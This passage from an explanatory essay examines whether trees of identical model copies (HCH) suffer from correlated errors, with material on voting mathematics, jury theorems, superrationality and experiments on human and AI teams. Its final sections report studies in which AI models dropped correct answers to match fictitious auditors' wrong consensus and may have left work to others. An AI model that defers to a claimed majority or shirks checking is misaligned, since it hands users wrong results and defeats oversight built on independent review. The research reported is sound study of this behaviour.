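| Three, independent | 3.3 | 3.6% |
| Five, independent | 0.01 | 99% |
| Five, with 1% of errors shared | 11 | 0.0015% |

A majority of three independent voters is wrong only when at least two err together, which happens about three times in a million. With five voters, at least three must err together, which is about 300 times rarer. But if all five share a mistake, the vote is unanimous and wrong. Even rare shared errors therefore undo most of the benefit of going from three voters to five, and asking 500 copies instead of five would still leave about 11 wrong answers.

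These figures apply when the five copies voting on a question share the same subquestions and answers. If each copy instead asked its own ten subquestions, and five copies voted on each, the tree would need about 80 billion copies.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab (2025) used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. For each move, the system made a fresh call to gpt-4.1-mini, giving it the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position. It repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

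If each call is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer, the chance that the right answer first gets k votes ahead is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

At an error rate of one in a thousand, requiring a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of a perfect run, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long needs little extra voting per step.

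Errors were not fully independent even in this simple task. In a trial on 10,000 random steps, two separate runs never failed on the same step. But in the full run, when the system accepted long or badly formatted responses, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance. Meyerson and colleagues discarded such responses as signs of confusion, which removed some of the shared errors. One step still took 18 rounds of voting. Hanoi suits voting unusually well, because each position has one right move and a program can tell whether two answers match.

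In HCH, a copy might have to judge whether five written answers agree, and it could judge wrongly. Evans and Schulman (2003) discuss von Neumann's scheme, in which a component takes the majority of three results. If the component fails at least one time in six, its output is less reliable than any single result it receives, as long as each result is right more than half the time. A copy would presumably do better, but copies that misread the vote once in a thousand times would still put about 1,111 errors back into the tree, however many voters there were.

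### How many independent voices a crowd contains

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula, credited to Boland (1989) and Ladha (1992), for how many independent voters a crowd is worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r).

N is the number of voters and r is the correlation between any two of them, from 0 if their errors are unrelated to 1 if they always err together. The formula compares crowds by how much their share of correct votes varies by chance. For N independent voters who are each right with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p)/N. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (N − 1)r, so the share varies as much as it would in a smaller independent crowd. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out that this variance never falls to zero, however many voters are added.

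As N grows, the effective number of independent voters approaches 1/r. A million copies count as about 100 independent voters if r is 0.01, 10 if r is 0.1 and two if r is 0.5.

The formula can understate the harm from shared errors. In the last row of the table, r is about 0.01 and the five voters count as 4.8, yet the chance of a flawless tree falls from 99% to almost nothing. When a million answers must all be right, success depends on how often a majority of voters err together, which is so rare that it barely affects an average measure of variation.

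Copies' mistakes can be correlated even when the copies don't influence each other, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a copy is right 90% of the time on half of its yes-or-no questions and 30% of the time on the other half, where a plausible wrong answer misleads it. One copy alone is right on 60% of all questions. A majority vote of a million copies is right on almost all the easier questions and wrong on almost all the misleading ones, so it scores about 50%. Voting lowers the score here because it makes a likely mistake on a misleading question almost certain.

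Voting tolerates more mistakes when a question has many possible answers. If 30% of copies reach the right answer and the rest scatter among dozens of wrong ones, the right answer still gets the most votes. This helps with arithmetic slips, which produce many different wrong answers, but much less with a convincing fallacy that leads all the copies to the same one.

### Why copies would make the same mistakes

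Even people who have never met make many of the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program to the same specification without discussing it with one another. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program handled more than 99% of a million test cases correctly, and six never failed.

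However, at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. The reported statistics imply that this would have happened about 126 times if the failures had been independent. On two of the cases, eight programs failed. The students had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. For example, three points lie on a line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two angles.

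The experiment does not show that redundancy is useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton, which found that several versions may still give worthwhile gains even if they aren't independent. But the students in the experiment had different educations and work experience, whereas copies of a model have the same blind spots because they had the same training.

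The closest human measurement to a vote among copies comes from people answering the same question repeatedly. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analysed about 1.2 million guesses from three competitions run by a Dutch casino chain. Visitors estimated how many small objects were in a container, and many guessed more than once. Averaging one person's guesses improved accuracy, but averaging a large number of guesses from one person was barely better than averaging two guesses from different people.

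They then separated each person's consistent bias from the random variation between guesses. The biases had about twice the variance of the random variation, which makes r about two-thirds. By the formula, endless guesses from one person are worth about 1.5 guesses from different people. The correlation was above 0.8 for guesses made at the same time and about 0.5 for those made weeks apart. The higher figure may fit copies better, because they all start from the same moment.

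The comparison between one person's repeated guesses and copies' answers is imperfect. A person who guesses five times remembers the earlier guesses, which may pull the later ones towards them, whereas copies work separately. But a visitor hoping to win €100,000 had a reason to spread out her guesses that a copy lacks. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* also tested decisions about whether two photographs showed the same face, and reports that combining one person's repeated decisions helped, but less than combining different people's decisions. In that study, a delay of several days made no significant difference.

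Skill may reduce the benefit of repetition further. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) asked people to estimate how many asterisks they had just seen. At first, averaging one person's estimates improved accuracy. After 12 practice trials with feedback, people were much more accurate but gave nearly the same estimate each time, so averaging no longer helped. A well-trained copy would therefore make smaller errors, but averaging its answers with those of other copies would be less likely to correct them.

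AI models share errors too. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found that asking AI about trading repeatedly produced the equivalent of only 1.03 independent opinions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors.

Carelessness can be a shared error, because a dull question, or the thought of a million other workers, would affect every copy at once. Suppose a question has a trap that a copy avoids only if it does a final check, and copies skip the check 10% of the time. If five copies each skip it independently, a majority falls into the trap 0.9% of the time. If whatever tempts one copy to skip the check tempts all five, a majority falls into the trap 10% of the time, about 12 times as often, even though the copies are equally careless on average.

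### Christiano's proposal

Christiano proposed "reliability amplification" as a way to protect a tree of this kind from unreliable workers. He was mainly worried about an agent that occasionally acts against its user's intentions, but much of the reasoning also applies to one that makes slips. Suppose ten agents contribute to a decision, each fails 1% of the time, and one failure ruins the result. The combination then fails about 10% of the time. Each further round of combining agents raises the failure rate, so something must lower it between rounds.

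In his scheme, three agents discuss a problem and each proposes an action. They then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. If one agent has failed, the other two can still outvote it if they recognise each other's proposals as good. In the best case, this reduces a failure rate of e to about 3e², so one in a thousand becomes three in a million. Combining three such trios, or nine agents in all, reduces the rate to about three in a hundred billion, which gives the example tree a 99.997% chance of containing no failure.

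These figures hold only if the agents fail independently. Christiano assumes that an agent has a small chance of failing on any question, so another attempt will probably succeed. If certain questions make the agent fail nearly every time, all three agents will usually fail on them, and the vote makes failure more likely. He treats such questions as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification.

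Besides independence, Christiano assumes that the agents are about equally able, which copies are by definition, and that the sound ones can agree on an answer. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the sound agents can't settle on the same good answer, a vote may not identify the bad one. Discussion also takes time away from thinking, which is a problem for a copy that has only 15 minutes.

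### Votes that nobody needs

Voting in a large group may also give members little reason to be careful. The encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* traces the mathematical case for large groups to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters choose between two options, err independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. The theorem takes each voter's accuracy as given. But jurors have to pay attention to be accurate, and one juror's attention can change the verdict only if the others are evenly split.

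For N voters, where N is odd and each is right with probability z, Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2017), in *Voting with endogenous information acquisition*, give the chance of an even split among the others as

C(N − 1, (N − 1)/2) × (z(1 − z))^((N − 1)/2),

where C counts the ways of choosing half of the other voters. If 1,000,001 voters each toss a fair coin, one vote decides the result about once in 1,250 times. This is far more often than one in a million, but a fair coin is also the most favourable case. If each voter is right 51% of the time, a tie among the others is so improbable that it would never happen in practice.

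Mukhopadhaya (2003), in *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, concluded that jurors in a larger jury have less incentive to be attentive, so a larger jury may make worse decisions. Persico (2004), in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, similarly found that identical voters gather less information than would be best for the group, because each must do all the work of learning something that benefits everyone. This can happen even when the voters, like copies, all want the same outcome.

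Bhattacharya and colleagues tested the theory on 368 students, who voted on whether their group's jar was red or blue. If the majority was right, every member received 100 points. In one version, a student could pay 8 points to draw a ball that matched the jar's colour 70% of the time. Drawing a ball raised her chance of voting correctly from 50% to 70%, so it was worth 20 points multiplied by the chance that the others were evenly split. That chance had to be at least 40% for the ball to be worth 8 points. In a group of three whose other members have both drawn balls, the chance is 42%. In a group of seven it never exceeds 31%, so the theory predicts that nobody pays and that the group does no better than a coin toss.

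The students paid much more often than that. The share who paid was 58% in groups of three, 51% in groups of seven and 46% in groups of 13. Groups of these sizes chose the right colour 64.5%, 71% and 76% of the time, so the larger groups did better. When the ball revealed the colour for certain, the share who paid fell more steeply, from 82% in groups of three to 56% in groups of seven, and accuracy fell from 99% to 95%. People therefore leave the work to others most clearly when one informed person would be enough, which resembles a group of copies who can all solve the same easy question.

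Theorists also disagree about how much an oversized group hurts accuracy. Koriyama and Szentes (2009), in *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, proved in a related model that an oversized committee, however large, does better than one two members short of the ideal size. Spencer, Levine and Bag (2006), in *A note on: jury size and the free rider problem*, found that if jurors settle into different roles, accuracy stops rising at a certain size but does not fall. Identical copies would struggle to divide up the roles, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

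Guha's *Secret ballots and costly information gathering* considers jurors who are more likely to be wrong than right if they don't pay attention. Identical jurors may then all pay high attention or all pay low attention. They can remain inattentive because a mostly inattentive jury is so likely to be wrong that one attentive member would rarely correct the verdict. Guha argues that a social norm against shirking leads jurors to pay high attention.

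### When the belief is true

The table shows how often one copy's independent slip changes the answer that goes up to the next copy.

| Copies that answer the question | Chance that one copy's slip changes the answer |
|---|---|
| That copy only | 100% |
| Three, if the others err once in 1,000 questions | 0.2% |
| Five, if the others err once in 1,000 questions | 0.0006% |
| 1,000,001, if the others guess between two options | 0.08% |

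A copy that believes its errors hardly matter is badly wrong if it is the only one working on a question and the copy above needs the answer but cannot check it. That answer is just as necessary however many copies work elsewhere in the tree. A copy near the top is also wrong to believe this, because one badly worded question from it can waste the work of thousands of others.

One of five independent voters is right to believe that its own mistakes rarely matter, and the belief stays nearly correct even if all five become careless. Suppose every copy in the tree starts to err once in a hundred questions instead of once in a thousand. One copy's mistake still changes the result of its vote only 0.06% of the time, but the chance that every vote in the tree gives the right answer falls from 99% to 0.002%.

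## Does it change anything that the others are identical?

When five identical copies vote on the same question, each can reason that its own vote hardly matters, so it may as well skip a tedious check. Because the copies are identical, if one skips the check, the others probably will too, and all five may make the same mistake. Philosophers disagree about whether this similarity gives each copy a reason to do the check.

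### Two players who think alike

The argument comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, describes a version in which each player can take a thousand dollars or leave it, and each receives a million if the other leaves her thousand. Lewis compares this with Newcomb's problem, in which a player receives the million if a predictor foresaw that she would leave the thousand. One way to predict someone's choice is to put a replica of her in the same situation and watch, and the other prisoner is such a replica, though usually a poor one.

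Let p be the chance that both players make the same choice. A player who leaves the thousand can expect p × $1,000,000, and one who takes it can expect $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000. Leaving it has the higher expected payoff if p is above 0.5005, so the players' choices need to match only slightly more than half the time.

This calculation uses evidential decision theory, which judges a choice by the outcome one would expect after learning that one had made it. Causal decision theory, which Lewis favored, counts only what the choice causes. One's own choice doesn't affect whether the other player takes her thousand, so taking one's own always adds a thousand dollars. Lewis would take it "no matter how much alike the two partners may be". José Luis Bermúdez later disputed that the two puzzles are the same, and Céspedes (2013) defended Lewis on that point in *There are replicas and replicas*.

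In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, Leslie (1991) thinks Lewis underestimated his own example. Leslie imagines a symmetrical universe in which a man faces his mirror-image double. When the man throws a stone at a bird, the double throws one too. The man does not cause the second throw, but he can ensure it by throwing his own stone. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it as good as causing for getting things done.

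Leslie then has the man play a prisoner's dilemma against a computer replica that has just matched him in biting his tongue and waving his arms. Leslie argues that it would be foolish to defect in the hope that the replica will do something different, and that there could be strong reasons to cooperate even if it matched him only 92% of the time. A causal theorist can reply that people who cooperate with their replicas do well because their opponents cooperate, and that each would have done better by defecting.

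In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reached Leslie's conclusion by comparing the dilemma to arithmetic. Two children in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. Similarly, he argues, if reasoning alone determines whether to cooperate, all good reasoners in the same position will reach the same answer. They will therefore all cooperate or all defect, and each of them would prefer that they all cooperate. Hofstadter calls players superrational if they reason this way and rely on each other to do so. The alignment researcher Abram Demski notes that Hofstadter never published a full theory, but infers the principle that in a symmetric game, a player should reason as if they controlled the other player's policy.

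Hofstadter denied that this involves magic. A girl who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 also changes her mind about what the other children wrote, but her correction doesn't change their papers.

The argument assumes that reason gives only one answer, which is doubtful when thinkers as able as Lewis and Hofstadter disagree. It does not need that assumption when the contributors are copies, because copies share the same opinions, right or wrong. Copies of Hofstadter would cooperate with each other, and copies of Lewis would defect against each other, in both cases expecting their fellow copies to do the same.

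### Advice for a tired copy

Suppose again that five copies vote on a question with a trap that only a final check can avoid. A right answer is worth 100 points, counted once for the whole tree, and each check takes 1 point of effort.

On the causal view, a copy should consider how likely its own check is to change the result. It changes the result only if exactly two of the other four copies check. If each of them checks with probability p, the chance of this is 6p²(1 − p)², which is above 1% when p is between about 4% and 96%. The tired copy should therefore check if it is unsure what the others will do, and rest if it is nearly certain that they will check or nearly certain that they won't.

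A superrational copy compares everyone checking, which yields 100 − 5 = 95 points, with nobody checking, which yields none, so it does the check.

The two views differ most when a copy notices that it is about to give up. This is alarming on the superrational view, because the other four are probably about to give up too. On the causal view it is a reason to give up, since one check cannot change the outcome of a vote that the other four have already lost.

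If a copy is the only one with its question, its check matters in its own right and may be worth doing on either view. Being identical also matters less than it seems when copies have different questions. Suppose each of the million copies at the bottom of the tree could spend a minute on a check that slightly improves the final answer, and that these improvements add up. A superrational copy compares a million improvements with a million minutes, which is the same ratio as one improvement to one minute. If the check isn't worth one copy's minute, every superrational copy will therefore skip it. Considering the others changes the decision only if a copy counts everyone's improvements but only its own minute.

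Copies with different questions are also less reliable guides to each other, since one may be bored while another is fascinated. How alike they must be depends on the stakes. In Lewis's general formula, the chance that they decide alike must exceed (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the small prize divided by that of the large one. If resting is worth half as much to a copy as the other's diligence, the chance must exceed 75%, rather than 50.05%.

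### One rule for every copy

Sometimes identical players do badly if they all do the same thing. In Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, each of twenty people may send a telegram, and a sole sender wins a billion dollars. Nobody wins if all of them send one or if none does. If everyone must follow the same rule, the best one is to send a telegram with a probability of 1 in 20, which produces exactly one telegram about 38% of the time.

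The volunteer's dilemma needs a similar rule. In this game, everyone gains b if at least one person volunteers, and each volunteer loses c. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, noted that in the game's ordinary equilibrium each person can expect only b − c, the same as she would get by always volunteering.

Copies who know that they will all follow the same rule can look for the best one. If each abstains with probability q, each can expect

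b(1 − q^N) − c(1 − q).

Increasing q slightly saves effort at a rate of c and loses benefit at a rate of bNq^(N − 1). Under the best rule the two rates are equal, so

q^(N − 1) = c/(bN).

The table compares this rule with the ordinary equilibrium when c is a tenth of b.

| Number of copies | Nobody acts, ordinary equilibrium | Nobody acts, best common rule | Average number who act, best common rule |
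|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.25% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 7.7% | 0.6% | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 0.01% | 9.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0% | 0.00001% | 16.1 |

Concern for others can lead to the same rule without any superrational reasoning. Archetti (2009), in *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group*, studied animals that must decide whether to raise the alarm about a predator. If r is now the genetic relatedness between group members, the equilibrium is

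q^(N − 1) = c/(b[1 + r(N − 1)]).

The value of r is 0 for unrelated animals, which gives the ordinary equilibrium, and 1 for clones, which gives the best common rule. In a group of ten, with c again a tenth of b, the chance that nobody raises the alarm is 7.7% among unrelated animals, 1.2% among full siblings and 0.6% among clones. Copies that valued each other's gains as much as their own could therefore follow the best common rule even if they all agreed with Lewis.

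These results assume that each copy gains separately. In HCH, however, a million copies produce one answer for one questioner. If the benefit is a single amount B and everyone's costs count, the total is

B(1 − q^N) − Nc(1 − q),

and the best rule is q^(N − 1) = c/B. This is the ordinary equilibrium again, and ten copies with c/B = 0.1 are back to failing 7.7% of the time. The common rule helped before because each copy had been ignoring the other nine copies' gains. When there is only one benefit, a copy that cares about it already counts all of it.

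In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result for teams whose members all receive the same payoff. If no small change to a shared rule would improve the team's payoff, no member can improve it by being the only one to depart from the rule. A copy that accepts the causal view and expects the others to follow the best rule therefore has no reason to put in less effort.

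But a team can have several rules of this kind, some much worse than others. In the trap example, one is to check about 96% of the time and another is never to check. Copies that reason causally could get stuck never checking, because each correctly believes that its own check would achieve nothing. Superrational copies would avoid this by choosing the better rule. So even when copies share a goal completely, it can matter which view they hold.

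Even the best common rule can lead identical contributors to do the same job and leave another undone. Emmons and colleagues give the example of two identical driverless taxis, with one group of people who need to go home and another who need to go to work. If each taxi picks a destination by tossing a coin, both go to the same place half the time and one group gets no ride. Assigning the taxis different destinations would always serve both groups.

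### Whether people choose this way

Hofstadter tested his idea by writing to twenty friends and asking each to choose once, to cooperate or defect, against all nineteen others. Each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Fourteen defected and received $43 each, while the six who cooperated received $15 each. Some cooperated for reasons unrelated to superrationality. One didn't want a magazine to record him as a defector, and another tossed a coin. The test was small and informal, but it suggests that clever people do not readily reason as Hofstadter hoped.

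People sometimes treat their own choices as evidence about others. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal Versus Diagnostic Contingencies*, asked 315 Stanford students to imagine an election with millions of voters. Some read that the result would depend on which party's supporters turned out in greater numbers, and others read that it would depend on voters who supported neither party. One vote would have the same effect in both cases, but students were more willing to vote when the result depended on the turnout of people like them. They also thought their party was more likely to win if they voted than if they stayed at home. Quattrone and Tversky called this the voter's illusion. The students only said what they would do in an imaginary country, which is weak evidence about real effort.

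Another experiment in the same paper measured behaviour by having students hold an arm in cold water before and after exercise. They had heard that a change in their tolerance signalled a healthy or an unhealthy heart. Of 38 students, 27 changed their tolerance in the direction that signalled good health, but only nine said they had tried to. So people may work harder to produce good news about themselves without admitting it, perhaps even to themselves.

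In *Thinking Through Uncertainty* (1992), Shafir and Tversky had 80 Princeton students play a series of prisoner's dilemmas against different opponents. Students cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the opponent had defected and 16% when they knew the opponent had cooperated, but 37% when they did not know. Shafir and Tversky suggested that people who are uncertain act as if their choice could influence the other player, though they don't really believe it can, and called this quasi-magical thinking. Alternatively, the students may not have thought through what they would do in each case. A copy never learns what the copies in other branches did, so it is always in the condition in which students cooperated most, though even then they usually defected.

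Research on social projection, people's tendency to expect others to behave as they do, supports the same conclusion. In 1977 Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee had groups of eight play a game for real money in which each player chose once whether to cooperate or defect. Defectors expected much more defection than cooperators did. This could be just because people who expect defection are more likely to defect. But the players' predictions also varied more than those of observers who made no choice, which suggests that choosing influenced what players expected of others.

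Twins are the closest available substitute for copies. In *Cooperation and Competition Between Twins* (Segal and Hershberger, 1999), 59 pairs of identical twins and 37 pairs of fraternal twins played many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, and the identical twins cooperated more. They may have reasoned that their twin would think the same way, but identical twins also tend to have closer relationships, and repeated rounds let players reward and punish each other, which copies cannot do.

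Results from the volunteer's dilemma are less encouraging for superrationality. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) cites an experiment by Healy and Pate in which acting cost a quarter of the benefit. People acted 51% of the time in pairs and 26% in groups of six, far less than the 88% and 47% that would be best if everyone followed the same rule. The ordinary equilibrium predicts 75% and 24%.

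Guha also reports that, in other experiments, someone in a large group nearly always volunteered, and suggests that this is because some people assume the worst and always act. A tree of copies could not depend on a few such members, because if one copy had that temperament, they all would, and every copy that noticed a flaw would report it.

Likeness can also undermine cooperation. Hofstadter describes another game, in which each of twenty players can push a button to receive $100, but everyone gets $1,000 if nobody pushes. Holding back is worthwhile only if there is more than a 10% chance that the other nineteen all hold back, so each of them must hold back with a probability of at least 89%. With a million players, each player's chance of pushing would have to be below about 2.3 in a million. A player who notices a slight doubt in herself can infer that the others have it too, which makes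 pushing more sensible and increases the doubt, an effect Hofstadter calls reverberant doubt. Similarly, a copy that noticed itself losing interest could conclude that the whole effort had already failed.

### Wrong as part of a set

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit gave a reason to take care that applies whether or not people are alike. He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims too slightly to notice. Together they cause agony, but each can say that nobody feels worse because of him. Parfit concluded that an act that harms no one by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm. By the same reasoning, a copy that skips a check can act wrongly even if the other voters' mistakes would have decided the result anyway.

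Parfit rejected the idea that people should simply divide the credit or blame. In one of his examples, four people are needed to save a hundred trapped miners. You could be the fourth, or you could save ten other people on your own while a fifth person takes your place. Your share of the miners' rescue would be 25 lives, which is more than ten, but if you join it, the ten people die when everyone could have been saved. Similarly, a copy that calculates its share of responsibility as about one millionth has learned little about how much harm its mistake could do.

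Julia Nefsky has raised the strong objection that Parfit's principle does not show what a person would achieve by acting differently. A copy controls only its own check. If the other four skip theirs, the answer is wrong whatever it does, and belonging to a harmful set does not make its check useful. A superrational copy can meet this objection because it treats the decision as one for all five. On the causal view, the objection stands whenever the check would make no difference. If the check might make a difference, the copy can weigh that chance without Parfit's principle.

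### Copies with the same goals

Copies might not need philosophical arguments if they all wanted the same thing. Alignment researchers disagree about how far this would spare HCH the problems of ordinary organisations. The more hopeful ones note that economists' theories of waste in firms mostly assume that people have different interests. Employees exaggerate their own contributions, for example, which makes it hard to tell whose work was useful. If everyone wanted the same result, much of this waste should disappear. Copies are also easy to make, at least in the thought experiment, so some could spend all their time coordinating the rest.

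Sceptics reply that most people in bureaucracies mean well, and that small companies whose staff get along and share a purpose still often struggle to coordinate. Honest people may not know how much a decision burdens each other. In one shared house during the pandemic, residents who trusted each other completely still spent hours negotiating what everyone could do, until they agreed that each would pay a fixed price per unit of infection risk. The sceptics add that people tend to reflexively hide evidence against their own answers, and that copies would inherit the habit.

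The sceptics' examples come from organisations whose members have something to gain personally, so it is hard to tell how much trouble would remain without that motive. The optimists rely partly on imagining how well a team of oneself would work. One sceptic suspects that most people expect a bureaucracy of themselves to work better than real ones, and that most of them are wrong.

Karnofsky's sketch of life as a temporary copy shows how copies could come to want different things. The original and the copy were the same person the night before and still love the same people, but each wants to be the one whose life continues. The original reminds the reluctant copy that people they both care about are counting on it, that they both agreed to the plan, and that the copy has the more enjoyable half of the report. When this fails, the original offers the copy retirement in a slower virtual community,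 or a permanent life at normal speed if neither of them ever makes a temporary copy again. Two helpers in HCH would have less to quarrel about because they are in the same position. Conflict is more likely between a helper and whoever benefits from its work.

Copies with shared goals would not be tempted to profit at each other's expense, but concentrating would still take effort. Like the jurors in the voting models, copies that all want the right answer may each rely on the others to do the tiring work of concentrating. Even if every copy cares equally about the final answer, each may be the only one that feels the strain of checking its own proof.

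Some inattention is involuntary. A copy may decide, for superrational reasons, to check every line and then find that its mind wandered around line 40. We can't tell from the error counts in Harkins and Petty's screen-watching experiment whether the less careful students decided to relax or just drifted. If they drifted, a shared goal or superrational reasoning might not have kept them alert. Copies reading the same proof might even drift at the same line, and then a vote among them would not catch a gap in the proof there.

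## Do teams of AI agents show the same losses?

Developers often have identical copies of an AI model, known as agents when they carry out tasks, work on a problem together. Nobody can copy a person, so these teams are the nearest existing thing to HCH. They don't reliably beat a single agent. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed and highly dependent on the task.

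Some researchers describe the disappointing cases with terms from social psychology, such as the Ringelmann effect, the bystander effect and loafing. They use these terms for three different things. In the first, an agent puts less work into its part because others are involved. In the second, an agent does the work but then gives way to a majority. In the third, every agent works as hard as it would alone but reaches the same answer as the rest, so the extra agents add nothing. Psychologists would call only the first of these loafing.

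### Thirty agents with one answer

In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured how much agents repeat each other. They mostly used small models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, in teams of up to 30. Each agent first answered a question alone. In each of two further rounds of debate, it saw its teammates' answers and could revise its own. In one control condition, the agent instead saw only its own earlier answer, presented as a teammate's. In another, it saw answers to unrelated questions.

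The researchers summarised the variety of answers as an effective team size, which is 1 if all 30 agents agree and 30 if they all differ. The table shows what their fitted curves imply for 30 copies of a 7-billion-parameter model.

| What the agents had seen | General multiple choice | Science multiple choice | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| Their own earlier answer | 1.2 | 1.3 | 5.8 |
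| Answers to unrelated questions | 1.5 | 1.8 | 6.3 |
| Their teammates' answers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

After debate, the answers of 30 agents to multiple-choice questions varied about as much as those of 1.2 independent agents. The agents had given nearly identical answers before they saw each other's, so debate did not cause the lack of variety. On the maths problems, where an answer could be any number, debate made their answers converge.

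The convergence hardly affected accuracy. On the maths problems, accuracy rose from about 10% to 28% when agents reconsidered their own answers, and to 26% when they debated. Most of the benefit of debate therefore seems to come from agents reconsidering their answers.

A low effective team size does harm only when the agents agree on a wrong answer, since 30 agents who all give the right answer also count as one. A stronger model that reasoned step by step got 87% of the general multiple-choice questions right on its own, and five copies of it had an effective team size of 1.02 after debate.

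Bertalanič and Fortuna also compared their agents with human groups, estimating correlations of 0.56 to 0.85 between debating agents and 0.02 to 0.35 between people. They inferred the human figures from published data on group output, by calculating what correlation would produce the same decline per person, rather than by comparing people's answers. The 0.35 comes from the students who clapped and shouted for Latané and colleagues. Their loudness fell almost exactly as acoustics predicts, so that figure may mostly reflect sound waves cancelling out.

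It is probably fairer to compare the AI agents with one person guessing repeatedly in the Dutch casino competitions. The correlation between one person's guesses was about two-thirds, within the range for the AI agents, although agreement between answers is not quite the same as correlation between numerical guesses.

Bertalanič and Fortuna call the resemblance to human groups "a structural analogy" and do not claim that their agents show social loafing. They measured overlap between answers, which does not establish loafing because an agent that works hard can still repeat what 29 others have written.

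### Auditors who did not exist

Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, used 22,500 runs of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to study what a model does when it believes others are involved. In each run, the model had to find an identification number by linking three facts scattered among computer log entries. The prompt offered a wrong number as a preliminary guess.

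In most runs, Shehata and Li told the model that one or more named AI models would audit its answer and correct any errors. When there were two or more auditors, they also told it that the auditors had already agreed on the wrong number. The auditors were fictitious. Shehata and Li surrounded the puzzle with text from three benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), but did not score the benchmarks' own questions. The table gives the share of correct answers for some combinations.

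| Model and source of surrounding text | No auditors | One, with no stated view | Two, agreed on the wrong number | Five, agreed on the wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, general assistant tasks (GAIA) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4, software problems (SWE-bench) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.4, long conversations (Multi-Challenge) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
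| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GAIA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the wrong number in about one of its 7,500 runs, but with the long conversations it found the correct number only about half the time, whether or not the prompt mentioned auditors.

Most of these losses look like conformity, though Shehata and Li call them "cognitive loafing". Accuracy usually collapsed only when the auditors had supposedly agreed on a wrong answer. If the models had been leaving the work to others, even a single auditor assigned to correct errors should have lowered their accuracy, but one auditor with no stated view changed it by at most 0.04 in eight of the nine combinations of model and text.

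The exception was GPT-5.4 with the long conversations. Its accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.25 with one auditor, although it adopted the wrong number only 7% of the time. It may have left the puzzle to the auditor, or the longer prompt may have distracted it.

Diffusion of responsibility also predicts that accuracy keeps falling as auditors are added. But GPT-5.4 was somewhat more accurate with five auditors than with two on two of the three kinds of text. This is weak evidence against diffusion, because the auditors' identities changed along with their number. The experiment also had no condition with several auditors who had expressed no opinion, which a proper test would need.

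GPT-5.4's written reasoning suggests that it sometimes did the work and then discarded its result in favor of another agent's, which saves no effort. On the software problems with two auditors, judges rated its use of the relevant facts 3.4 out of 5 on average, yet it answered correctly only 23% of the time.

Giving a model auditors of its own kind had no consistent effect on its performance. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.64 on GAIA when all five auditors were supposedly Gemini models and 0.80 when they were all GPT models. GPT-5.4 also did worse with GPT auditors than with Claude auditors on SWE-bench, but it did better with GPT auditors on GAIA.

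OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released newer models since, so these scores may be out of date. The differences between the three models are more informative, because they show that a model doesn't have to give in to a declared majority. A copy in HCH would face this pressure only if the copy that asked the question included other copies' opinions in it.

### Agents that leave the work to a partner

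Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) report the closest AI equivalent of doing less work in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*. They studied pairs of agents that ran on the same model with different instructions. The agents took turns, with one planning and monitoring the solution to a maths problem and the other carrying out the steps. The existing training method rewarded the pair only for the final answer.

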